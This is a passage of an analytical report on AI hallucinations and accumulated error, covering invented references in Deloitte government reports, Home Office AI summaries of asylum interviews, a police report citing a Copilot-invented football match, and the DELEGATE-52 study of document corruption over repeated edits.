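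FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, discussed AI hallucination in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. Its examples include misinterpreted rules and inaccurate client or market data that could influence a decision. FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used, and have people check the output regularly. It also warns that an AI agent's work can be hard to trace when it involves many steps. FINRA's existing rules apply whether or not a firm uses AI.

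Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported in June 2025 that the country's six largest audit firms were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. A firm that does not measure this has no good way to tell whether AI has introduced errors into its work.

Few public cases link a language model's mistake to a financial loss or a correction to published accounts. The best-known corrections involve written reports, such as the one KPMG withdrew and some that consultants wrote for governments. Yet many executives in the survey FM magazine described knew of AI errors that had got past their companies' checks.

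Finance has nothing quite like the opposing lawyer who looks for invented cases and the judge who describes them in a public decision. A company that finds a wrong figure before publication can change it. If the figure is already public but the error is too small to affect investors' decisions, the company may be able to correct it in the next set of accounts without an announcement. In a formal correction, the company has to explain what was wrong with the figures, but not necessarily which software produced them. Banks and advisers also tend to settle disputes with clients privately.

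Existing checks may also be catching most serious errors, or firms may be keeping models away from their final accounts. The lack of public cases fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence that AI output in finance is safe.

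## Checking AI output in government

Governments publish many of their documents, so outsiders can find errors that a private company would have corrected quietly. But some AI output never leaves the department that produced it, even when it could affect an asylum decision. How to check the output depends on what officials use it for. A report may shape policy for years, a summary may influence a decision about one person, and research may help justify using a public power, such as barring people from an event.

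### Invented references in two Deloitte reports

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte, reviewing the computer systems that automatically penalise people on welfare. Deloitte had charged A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for the report.

Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor there, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. The title was outside her field, and the book did not exist. According to Newsday (2025), Rudge found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a federal court judge. He considered the quotation more serious than the false references because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report. An official who knew less about the field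 than Rudge might have found the book plausible, but could have checked a library catalogue.

The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, and a corrected version replaced the report on 3 October, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). The errors stood for about three months, including more than a month after they became public. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model through the Azure OpenAI service. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, but did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors.

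The other report was for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which released it in May 2025. It ran to 526 pages, cost nearly $1.6 million and advised on matters such as virtual care and retaining health workers. Its errors remained for six months, until a local news outlet, The Independent, published an investigation in November. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes citations of invented papers, some attributed to real researchers who said they had never worked together. One citation listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with.

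Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations". A client who had asked whether AI wrote the report could have received a truthful "no" without learning about its use for citations, which was the use that mattered.

### What "the findings are unaffected" means

Deloitte stood by its conclusions in both countries. *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the note in the corrected Australian report. Deloitte had fixed the references and its summary of a court case, *Amato*, and stated that the changes did not affect the report's substance, findings or recommendations. The department also said the recommendations had not changed.

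That shows only that the recommendations did not change. They may still be sound, since a review of computer systems can rely on the department's own records and use academic work only as background. Rudge thought the consultants had cited his colleagues as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading them. If so, the false references may not have supported anything important, but they made the report look better researched than it was. The legal errors are harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who misunderstands a court case may judge a department's compliance against the wrong standard.

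Deloitte Canada's assurance is less convincing. The Independent found that the report drew on invented papers for conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. If the paper behind a figure does not exist, someone has to find another source for the figure or redo the analysis without it. The consultants may already have had a good basis for their claims and used AI only to find references afterwards. A table could settle the matter by listing each false reference, the statement it supported, and the current evidence for that statement.

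### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript than a comparison group. Staff logged their own cases, and the comparison group had only 15 people in each of the pilot's two phases.

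Specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers received it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The department later reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe, because the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to mislead a caseworker.

All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) includes results, obtained through freedom of information requests, from the department's checks since then.

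| | Pilot in 2024 | Live use from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% (45 summaries) |
| Reasons for failing | Inaccurate, or missing information | Low score for factual consistency, or not useful for getting to know the case |

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot, but the two rates measure different things. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Specialists gave a second review to 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and only 30 failed again. If all 30 came from the original 203, the failure rate after both reviews was about 15%.

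The newer standard is also weaker on omissions. Specialists score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this alone cannot fail the summary. If someone described two arrests in an interview, a summary that mentioned only one might still pass if everything in it was accurate and a specialist found it useful.

Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3%. Illingworth gets a similar figure by assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the department handles a month, but the true number of summaries may be quite different. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate a rough failure rate, however many summaries there are. The low share matters more to claimants, because specialists never look at most of the faulty summaries.

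Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced just 2,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 300 faulty ones. Caseworkers must therefore either miss most of the faults or see them and not report them.

Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that caseworkers have to read all the evidence in a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the problem, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. But the pilot did not test whether caseworkers noticed errors in the summaries. The summaries also had no references to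 the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted something had to search for the passage.

Asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the AI summary, and the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes an opinion by three barristers, who think this secrecy is likely to be unlawful. They argue that fairness entitles claimants to know about the AI and to see its summary, partly because claimants are well placed to correct it. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling.

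Asylum decisions made without AI set a low baseline. According to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a guide to the asylum system, the National Audit Office reported that 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". A good summary might help an overloaded caseworker avoid some of these. But EIN reports that 42.2% of decision-makers leave each year, typically after about 11 months in the job, so many of the people expected to notice a bad summary are new to the work.

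### AI records in social work

Social workers use AI tools to transcribe conversations with people in care and draft records. By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using such tools, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Some official records contained false warnings that a person had suicidal thoughts.

Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) reports that the institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. Social workers said the tools saved them time. But the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools, though their views on how reliable the tools are vary widely. Two people who sign the same kind of record may therefore have checked it very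 differently.

Like a clinician reviewing a note, a social worker may remember what the person said, but a manager or judge who reads the record months later wasn't there and can't check it from memory. A false warning about suicide is especially hard for these later readers to dismiss, because someone could die if they ignore a true one. The person in care could correct the false warning immediately if someone showed it to them.

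### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the city council on public events, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, citing in part disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before.

A later police report on the risks mentioned a November 2023 match in London between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

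The dates don't fit the explanation in many accounts that the invented match was the reason for the ban. The timeline below comes from a letter by Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, titled *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), and from the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the group | Accuracy |
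|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing | Broadly accurate |
| 10 October | Letter giving reasons for a ban | False claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 October | Spoken briefing, after which the group decided on the ban | Did not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24 October | Written report, for a fresh look at the decision | Repeated false claims from the letter and added more, including the invented match |

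The invented match therefore cannot have caused the original decision, though it could have helped keep the ban in place. The false claims in the letter arrived six days before the decision and may have done more damage. The police watchdog's account (IOPC, 2026) instead states that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with a decision on 16 October.

The invented match was also the easiest error to catch, because anyone could have looked up West Ham's results. The claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river was harder to catch. Dutch police told the inspectors that a Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Checkers who searched for news of someone in the water would have found this real incident, and only by reading further would they have learned that the report had reversed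 the roles.

AI does not explain all of the errors. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but Dutch police put the number at 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which overstated the part Maccabi fans had played in the disorder. Officers who already expect trouble from fans are unlikely to question a false story about those fans from an AI search. Some of the material in the 24 October report had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, whose staff might have been more sceptical.

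Guildford twice gave MPs a wrong explanation. In December he attributed the match to "social media scraping", and on 6 January he said the force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later. Nobody had told him about Copilot, so the committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, but it criticised his lack of curiosity. The head of an organisation may not know how a document was produced, so it is better to ask whoever did the research.

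The Home Secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026), and he is no longer chief constable. In August the watchdog announced that it was investigating him, as well as a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation has not yet concluded.

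### How government differs from private work

In a lawsuit, the other side receives the brief and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Asylum claimants and football fans have just as much reason to check the government documents that affect them, but they may never see them. The English prosecutor's invented precedent went unnoticed for months because it was in an internal record.

As with the pension letters, a tool can also repeat one mistake across many cases, and the people affected would find it hard to notice. If a summarising tool tended to drop dates that speakers corrected partway through an interview, each claimant would see only their own refusal and could not tell that hundreds of others had the same problem.

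Outsiders exposed most of the public errors described here. A legal researcher and a small news outlet caught the consultants' mistakes. In Birmingham, newspapers compared the police account with what Dutch officials said. The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI* reports that an ethics panel had earlier questioned whether the force should use AI at all. Errors that officials catch before publication rarely make the news, so these cases can't show what share outsiders find. They do show that a large fee, a well-known firm and senior approval are not evidence that anyone opened the references.

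### Commissioning and accepting AI-assisted work

If a transport department commissions a report on rural bus subsidies, for example, the contract should require the consultants to disclose with the first draft which AI tools they used and for which tasks, including searching for references. It should also let the department withhold the last payment until it has checked the references.

Someone in the department then opens the references one by one. Checking 200 references at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, and that staff time costs little compared with the fee for a large report. If the department can't spare the time, it can start with a random sample. If 10 of the 200 are false, a sample of 30 has an 81% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 97% chance. A single invented reference is reason enough to send the report back and have the consultants check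 the rest.

The consultants should also supply a table that links each finding to its evidence, so that the department can check and complete the table. In this invented example, the department fills in the last column.

| Finding | Evidence | What the checker found |
|---|---|---|
| An evening bus costs £9 per passenger | Operator's accounts, sheet 3 | The figure matches |
| Subsidies raise clinic attendance by 12% | A 2021 study, page 14 | The study is real, but the 12% is for one county |
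| Passengers prefer fixed timetables | A 2019 survey | No sign that the survey exists |

The department can accept the first finding, ask for the second to be narrowed, and reject the third until the consultants produce real evidence. If someone finds an error after publication, the same table helps the department check whether any finding depended on it. The table won't show important research that the report left out, so the department should also ask a subject specialist to read the draft.

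When a department uses an AI summary to decide a person's case, each statement in the summary should link to the transcript passage it's based on. The department should tell the person that AI wrote the summary and give them a copy early enough to correct it. This takes time, and some people will need a translation or a lawyer's help. If the department can't do this in every case, it could at least send the summary with any refusal. Whoever hears an appeal should read the transcript before the summary. Otherwise, an omission that misled the original decision-maker could mislead them too.

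Appeals work badly when a decision takes effect quickly, so most of the checking has to happen before the decision is made. The Birmingham group decided on the ban only three weeks before the match. Staff should mark every claim that came from an AI search, and someone outside the planning team should trace it to an original source. Publishing the reasons promptly, without any sensitive intelligence, would let outsiders object while the decision can still change.

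### Changes since these cases

West Midlands Police has barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate, in its final report of September 2026, told chief constables to put robust quality checks around any AI-assisted intelligence or risk assessment. The inspectorate also asked for new national guidance by the end of the year, under which members of safety advisory groups should declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output. These are recommendations, and declaring AI use helps only if someone also checks the output.

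The Home Office has disclosed less. In June the Information Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that it could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. Departments are supposed to list such tools on a public register, but the asylum tools were still missing in October. The Home Office says it began developing them before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively.

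The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says it regularly monitors the performance of its AI asylum tools and has promised to publish updated evaluations. These evaluations would need to count omissions as failures and test whether caseworkers notice them to be useful.

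## How errors build up over a long task

A lawyer checking a brief or a clinician checking a note compares one output with its source. In delegated work, an AI system carries out a task over many steps, and people check little or nothing in between. A treasurer might ask an agent to reorganise a year's accounts, convert them into another currency and write a summary, then read only the summary. Mistakes can enter at any step and carry forward into later ones, and the resulting damage is called accumulated error.

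*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage in 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Its test, DELEGATE-52, had 19 models edit documents repeatedly and scored how much of the original was left.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

The test uses real documents that the researchers found online, such as the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The researchers first ask the model to split the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. They then ask it to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage by comparing the model's final version with the original, without writing a correct answer for each task.

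The next pair of instructions might convert the amounts to euros and back, or put the ledger into another bookkeeping format and back. After ten round trips, the model has made 20 edits. Each edit takes place in a new session, in which the model gets the current version of the ledger, the instruction and a few irrelevant files, such as Hack Club's expense policy. The session doesn't include the model's earlier replies or, after the first edit, the original ledger.

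The researchers built 310 sets of documents like this one, each with about five to ten pairs of instructions. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process), or a few pages of ordinary prose.

For each field, a program breaks the document into its parts and compares their meaning with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. The score is roughly the percentage of the original content that remains.

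### What survived

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A short trial would not have revealed some of the differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but by the end Kimi K2.5 had kept 16 points more.

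Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code essentially intact. Python was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the content, the level at which the researchers consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with prose, and company earnings statements were among the harder documents. A programmer's good experience with an AI agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent can safely edit a firm's reports.

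Models lost more of the content in longer documents. In a separate test in five fields, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 edits, but only 59.9% in documents of about 10,000 tokens. The gap was only seven points after two edits. Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them made almost no difference to GPT 5.4's score after two edits, but raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

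The researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by six points on average, although GPT 5.4 lost only three. A program can rearrange a ledger without retyping it, but the models often rewrote files themselves instead of using code. GPT 4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%, so newer models may benefit more from the same tools. Tools would probably also help more with jobs that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, which the researchers had left out.

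### The arithmetic of accumulated error

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after its first round trip. If each of the ten round trips had removed the same proportion of what remained, the final share would have been

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56, or 56%

In fact 71.5% survived, and all the other models also kept more content than calculated. The rate of loss fell over time. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip, but in the fifth it lost 3.2% of what remained, and in the tenth 0.8%.

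The damage slows down partly because the instructions repeat. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the later round trips included edits the model had already made. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on one set of documents in each of 50 fields. GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% when it repeated the same pair ten times (the text of the paper gives 88.5%) and 66.9% when the pairs varied. An edit seems to do most of its damage the first time, so the damage might not slow down as much in an office where the requests are different every day.

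Averaging also contributes to the gap. Suppose half of the documents are easy and lose nothing, while the other half lose 11.4% of what remains in every round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is 5.7%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten round trips, the easy documents are still complete and the hard ones retain 30% of their content, for an average of 65%. The simple calculation gives 56% because it assumes every document loses 5.7% in each round trip.

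Very little of the gap comes from models repairing their mistakes. GPT 5.4's losses added up to 32.7 points per run and its final score was 28.5 points below perfect, so it regained about four points. Some of those points may have returned because a later edit tidied formatting that the scoring program could not read. A model that has only the current ledger usually can't tell that an amount was different ten edits ago. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60% and was still declining.

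These scores measure how much content survives, which is different from the chance that a document has no errors at all. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then

chance of no errors in *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

| Accuracy per step | No errors in 20 steps | No errors in 100 steps | Steps until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
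| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a tiny improvement on a short test, lets a model work about ten times as long before an error becomes more likely than not. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Neither assumption is quite true, so the table is a rough guide.

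### A few sudden drops

Although the average scores decline smoothly, in individual runs a model typically kept a document almost intact through several round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures caused about 80% of the damage, and slightly more for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

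| Model | Runs with a critical failure by edit 2 | By edit 10 | By edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% |

GPT 5.4's final score of 71.5% therefore doesn't describe a typical document well. In the 55% of runs with a critical failure, such failures lowered the score by about 48 points per run. In the other 45%, smaller losses averaged at most about 14 points. A clean start also gave only limited reassurance, because about 22% of GPT 5.4's runs with no critical failure in the first ten edits had one in the next ten.

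Stronger models were not much better at avoiding small errors. Their critical failures came later and in fewer runs.

The type of damage also changed as models improved. In 38 of the fields, the researchers counted items such as ledger entries or ingredients before and after editing. They treated a fall in the count as deletion and the rest of the damage as corruption, meaning content that was still there but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for the two Claude models. This method can miss a deletion if the model drops one entry and invents another. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the difference was smaller. Deletion made up 43% of GPT 4o's failures and 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

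A ledger's owner will probably notice if it shrinks from 120 entries to 90, but a ledger that still has all 120 looks normal even if 15 of the amounts are wrong. An AI executive quoted by IT Brew recommends comparing word counts for documents that should not change. This would catch deleted paragraphs but miss much of the damage done by stronger models. Upgrading to a better model may therefore leave fewer errors but make them harder to find.

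Missing items are easier to notice in a ledger than in a medical note, because a ledger has a definite number of entries to count.

### Why the damage can feel gradual

Users tend to describe errors that build up more slowly. One researcher, for example, described a "large, slow hallucination". Errors also grew from month to month in Penrose's bookkeeping test.

Both patterns can occur in the same task, because an error can enter suddenly and take a long time to have its full effect. In the earlier example of the company's financial year, the model gets the date wrong in a single step, and each later conclusion is slightly further from the truth than the one before. Someone who looks back over the work will remember a gradual decline, while a program that compared every version with the company's accounts would have recorded a sudden drop in accuracy at the step where the date went wrong.

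The two kinds of evidence also cover different work, since the researcher described a series of answers and DELEGATE-52 measures changes to a file. Even in DELEGATE-52, up to a fifth of the damage came from smaller losses. It is unclear how many users who remember a slow drift could say when the first mistake happened.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers, including the wrong ones, become part of its input. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely, using a task that takes no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn gave the model one word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a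 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers in the conversation. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the researchers put in more wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for larger models. They scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, so the earlier wrong totals did not count against it. Accuracy probably fell because a model predicts what is likely to come next, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is more likely.

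Reasoning seems to prevent this. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, the effect is probably weaker in current products than it was in 2025. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier conversation helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

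This mechanism can't explain much of the damage in the main DELEGATE-52 experiment, where every edit began in a new session without the model's previous replies. The errors carried over in the document itself. The reasoning models tested there, including o3, also lost content. Someone who edits a report through one long chat could have both problems.

### Committing too early

Conversations can also go wrong because the model answers before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks with complete instructions and revealed the details one message at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours, and must then abandon that answer when the last detail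 arrives.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the details came gradually instead of all at once. When the same details came as a list in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, so two users might get answers of very different quality from almost the same conversation.

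The models tended to propose complete solutions too soon, fill gaps with guesses, and then rely too heavily on those first attempts. Longer replies led to worse results, apparently because the model treated its own assumptions as the user's requirements. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from copying its earlier mistakes but not from building on an early guess.

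In a further experiment on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the details came gradually and 76.6% when a final message repeated them all. It scored 90.9% when it received the full list in a new conversation. GPT-4o had all the details in both of the last two cases, so the earlier messages probably account for most of the 14-point difference.

Suppose a tax adviser asks a model whether a client can claim a relief, and mentions three messages later that the client moved abroad in June. The model may adjust one paragraph of its advice and leave the others based on the assumption that the client lived in Britain all year. Because the reply mentions the move, the adviser may conclude that the model has taken it into account throughout.

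An AI model played the user in these conversations, and it revealed the details more mechanically than most people would. Researchers also disagree about the cause, though the tax adviser gets the same bad advice either way. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92–100% of the performance they had with complete instructions. This fits the view that the models have the ability, and it suggests that developers can fix much of the problem, but the paper also says that leading models still show the gap.

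### Why each step looks sound

People who delegate a long task usually compare each new version with the last one they saw, if they compare it with anything. This works badly once a version contains an error. In an invented example, a charity's ledger records a laptop at $1,200, and the exchange rate is €0.90 to the dollar.

| Step | Result | Does it follow from the step before? |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the ledger to euros | The laptop costs €1,800 | No, it should be €1,080 |
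| Split the ledger by category | The equipment file lists a laptop at €1,800 | Yes |
| Convert the files back to dollars | The laptop costs $2,000 | Yes |
| Merge the files and add up each category | Equipment spending is $800 too high | Yes |
| Write a summary for the trustees | The charity should spend less on equipment | Yes |

Only the first step is wrong, and the model does the rest correctly with a false figure. The treasurer will find no discrepancy by comparing the summary with the category totals, or by converting €1,800 back to dollars by hand. Finding the error requires checking the original ledger or the receipt, but by this stage the treasurer may have several newer files and no reason to open either.

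The first step is also easy to miss at the time. €1,800 is a believable price for a laptop, and someone who asked for a currency conversion is likely to check that the amounts are in euros and that a few look right. When the task is to reorganise a document, people look at the new arrangement and have less reason to reread the content, which was not supposed to change.

AI models can be unreliable judges of whether two versions of a document match. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how much of a document had survived. When the damaged version was about as long as the original, GPT 5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked much like the originals. For a ledger, a program that matches entries one by one is likely to do better.

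Errors are also harder to detect when each edit starts in a new session. Within one conversation, a model might detect that a laptop's price has changed from $1,200 to $2,000, but a new session starts with the $2,000 already in the user's document and no earlier price to compare it with.

### How far the results apply

The best models lost 25% of the content after 20 edits. IT Brew reported this as corrupting data "about one-quarter of the time", which confuses the amount of content lost with the frequency of failures. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many errors people would catch, although the headline of VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* called the errors "nearly impossible to catch".

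Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to the wider reaction to the research. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of whether users get their tasks done. It also points out that products built for particular kinds of work can add checks and specialised tools that the experiment's basic tool set lacked. This is a fair objection to applying the 25% figure to a commercial product. But the reply gives no measurements of how much these additions help, and Microsoft sells AI products for office work, so buyers still have reason to ask for test results.

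The design could overstate the damage that would occur in an office, since few people split a ledger and merge it again ten times, and many would look at the file at least once during 20 edits. It could also understate the damage, because the documents were short and the instructions complete, whereas real users often leave out details. An AI review of a sample of edits also found that the models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six, which probably made those edits easier to undo.

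The score can also miss an error in the middle of a round trip, because DELEGATE-52 measures only whether content survives editing. Suppose the model puts a taxi fare in the software file when it splits the ledger, then returns it to the right place when it merges the files. The final ledger and the score would both be perfect, but a treasurer who used the separate files to report spending by category would have published two wrong totals.

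All the models in the experiment date from March 2026 or earlier. GPT 4o, from November 2024, kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. At that pace, late-2026 models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra should do considerably better, but published DELEGATE-52 scores for them are hard to find.

Other tests from the summer of 2026 still found that models do worse on longer tasks. *DocOps* (2026), which gave agents 210 document-editing tasks, found that performance declined substantially when they had to keep track of a document's state over more steps. *NetlistBench* (2026) asked models to edit text files that describe electronic circuits, with each change depending on the others. A Claude model got 80% of the tasks right when they had three changes and 26% when they had 15, which is somewhat worse than the roughly 33% expected if every change carried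 the same independent risk of error. GPT-4.1 fell from 71% to 34%, which is better than the 18% expected on the same assumption. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the longest tasks from 0% to 31%.

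## How one error spreads through records and later work

Errors in the document-editing tests stayed inside one file, but in an office the finished file goes to other people, who may use it long after everyone has forgotten how much of it came from AI.

An error usually spreads when someone saves AI output as a record, the record no longer shows that AI wrote it, and later readers treat it as evidence. The false aspirin allergy described earlier could easily spread this way. The scribe drafts a note, the doctor signs it, and the note then looks like any other in her name. A month later, a hospital pharmacist sees what appears to be a doctor's record of an allergy, with no indication that the patient's answer was inaudible.

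If the clinic later found that its scribe invents allergies, labelling notes as AI-drafted would show which ones to recheck. The label might not make the pharmacist more careful, though, since general warnings have little effect.

### Invented references in biomedical papers

Scientific papers are a good place to measure the problem because their references are public and readers can check whether each cited work exists. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in healthcare at Columbia University, began looking into it after an AI tool inserted an invented source into one of his papers. The journal noticed the fake source, according to Bove's *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (2026).

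Topaz and his colleagues then audited 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and published the results in a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Many references include a code that links to the cited paper. Software fetched the record behind each code and compared it with the reference. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched four databases for the cited works in the remaining mismatches. The audit counted a reference as invented if the work appeared in none of the databases, and as an ordinary mistake if the work turned up under a different code.

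The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's report gives 4,406, apparently a misprint.) One paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026. Over the whole period, only about one checked reference in 24,000 was invented, and 91% of the affected papers had just one or two. In the worst example, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented, and all 18 were attributed to real urologists.

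The audit's count of fabricated references could be too high or too low. The method's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. But the audit excluded the 23% of references it could not verify, and those without a working identifier may be more likely to be invented. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, said the letter left out considerable detail about the methods, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

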